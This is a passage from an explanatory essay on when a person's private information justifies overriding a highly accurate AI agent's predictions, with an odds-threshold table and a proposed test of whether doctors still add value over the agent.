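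People's mistakes in using private information carry over more completely, because the people are the source of them. Some of these mistakes would do more harm. Amin and colleagues expect the overlap between a person's clues and an AI's to stay about the same while the AI draws on the same sources, but new sensors or kinds of data can change it. If the agent gains access to clues that only the doctor used to have, more of what she adds will be evidence it has already counted.

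The more accurate the agent, the stronger the evidence a private fact must also provide to justify overriding it. Suppose a person wants to reverse a yes-or-no prediction because of a fact the agent hasn't taken into account. If the agent is right 90% of the time, its odds of being wrong are 1 to 9. She should reverse the prediction only if the fact is more than nine times as common when the agent is wrong as when it is right.

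| How often the agent is right | How many times more common the fact must be when the agent is wrong |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 99 |
| 99.9% | 999 |

A broken leg would pass all three tests, since people with broken legs almost never go to the cinema, but a tired face would fail the first. Someone who kept overriding predictions as freely as the judges in the bail study would therefore reduce the accuracy of a superhuman agent more than that of an ordinary algorithm, even if her private information was just as good.

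As with the closed bridge, she would often do better to tell the agent what she has noticed. An agent that keeps track of its sources can also avoid counting the same evidence twice. It could even use her verdict alone, such as "admit this patient", as another input. The verdict would be worth including whenever it passed the swapping test, however inaccurate she was on her own.

That test would need to be adapted for a superhuman agent. Alur and colleagues warn that their method works poorly with a large number of inputs, and an agent that knew thousands of things about each patient would hardly ever see two who were alike. A hospital could instead pair patients to whom the agent gave the same risk, say 30%, and check whether the doctors had picked out the ones who went on to bleed. Success would show that the doctors could still improve on the agent's predictions, but not whether they had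 better facts or had reasoned better from the same ones.
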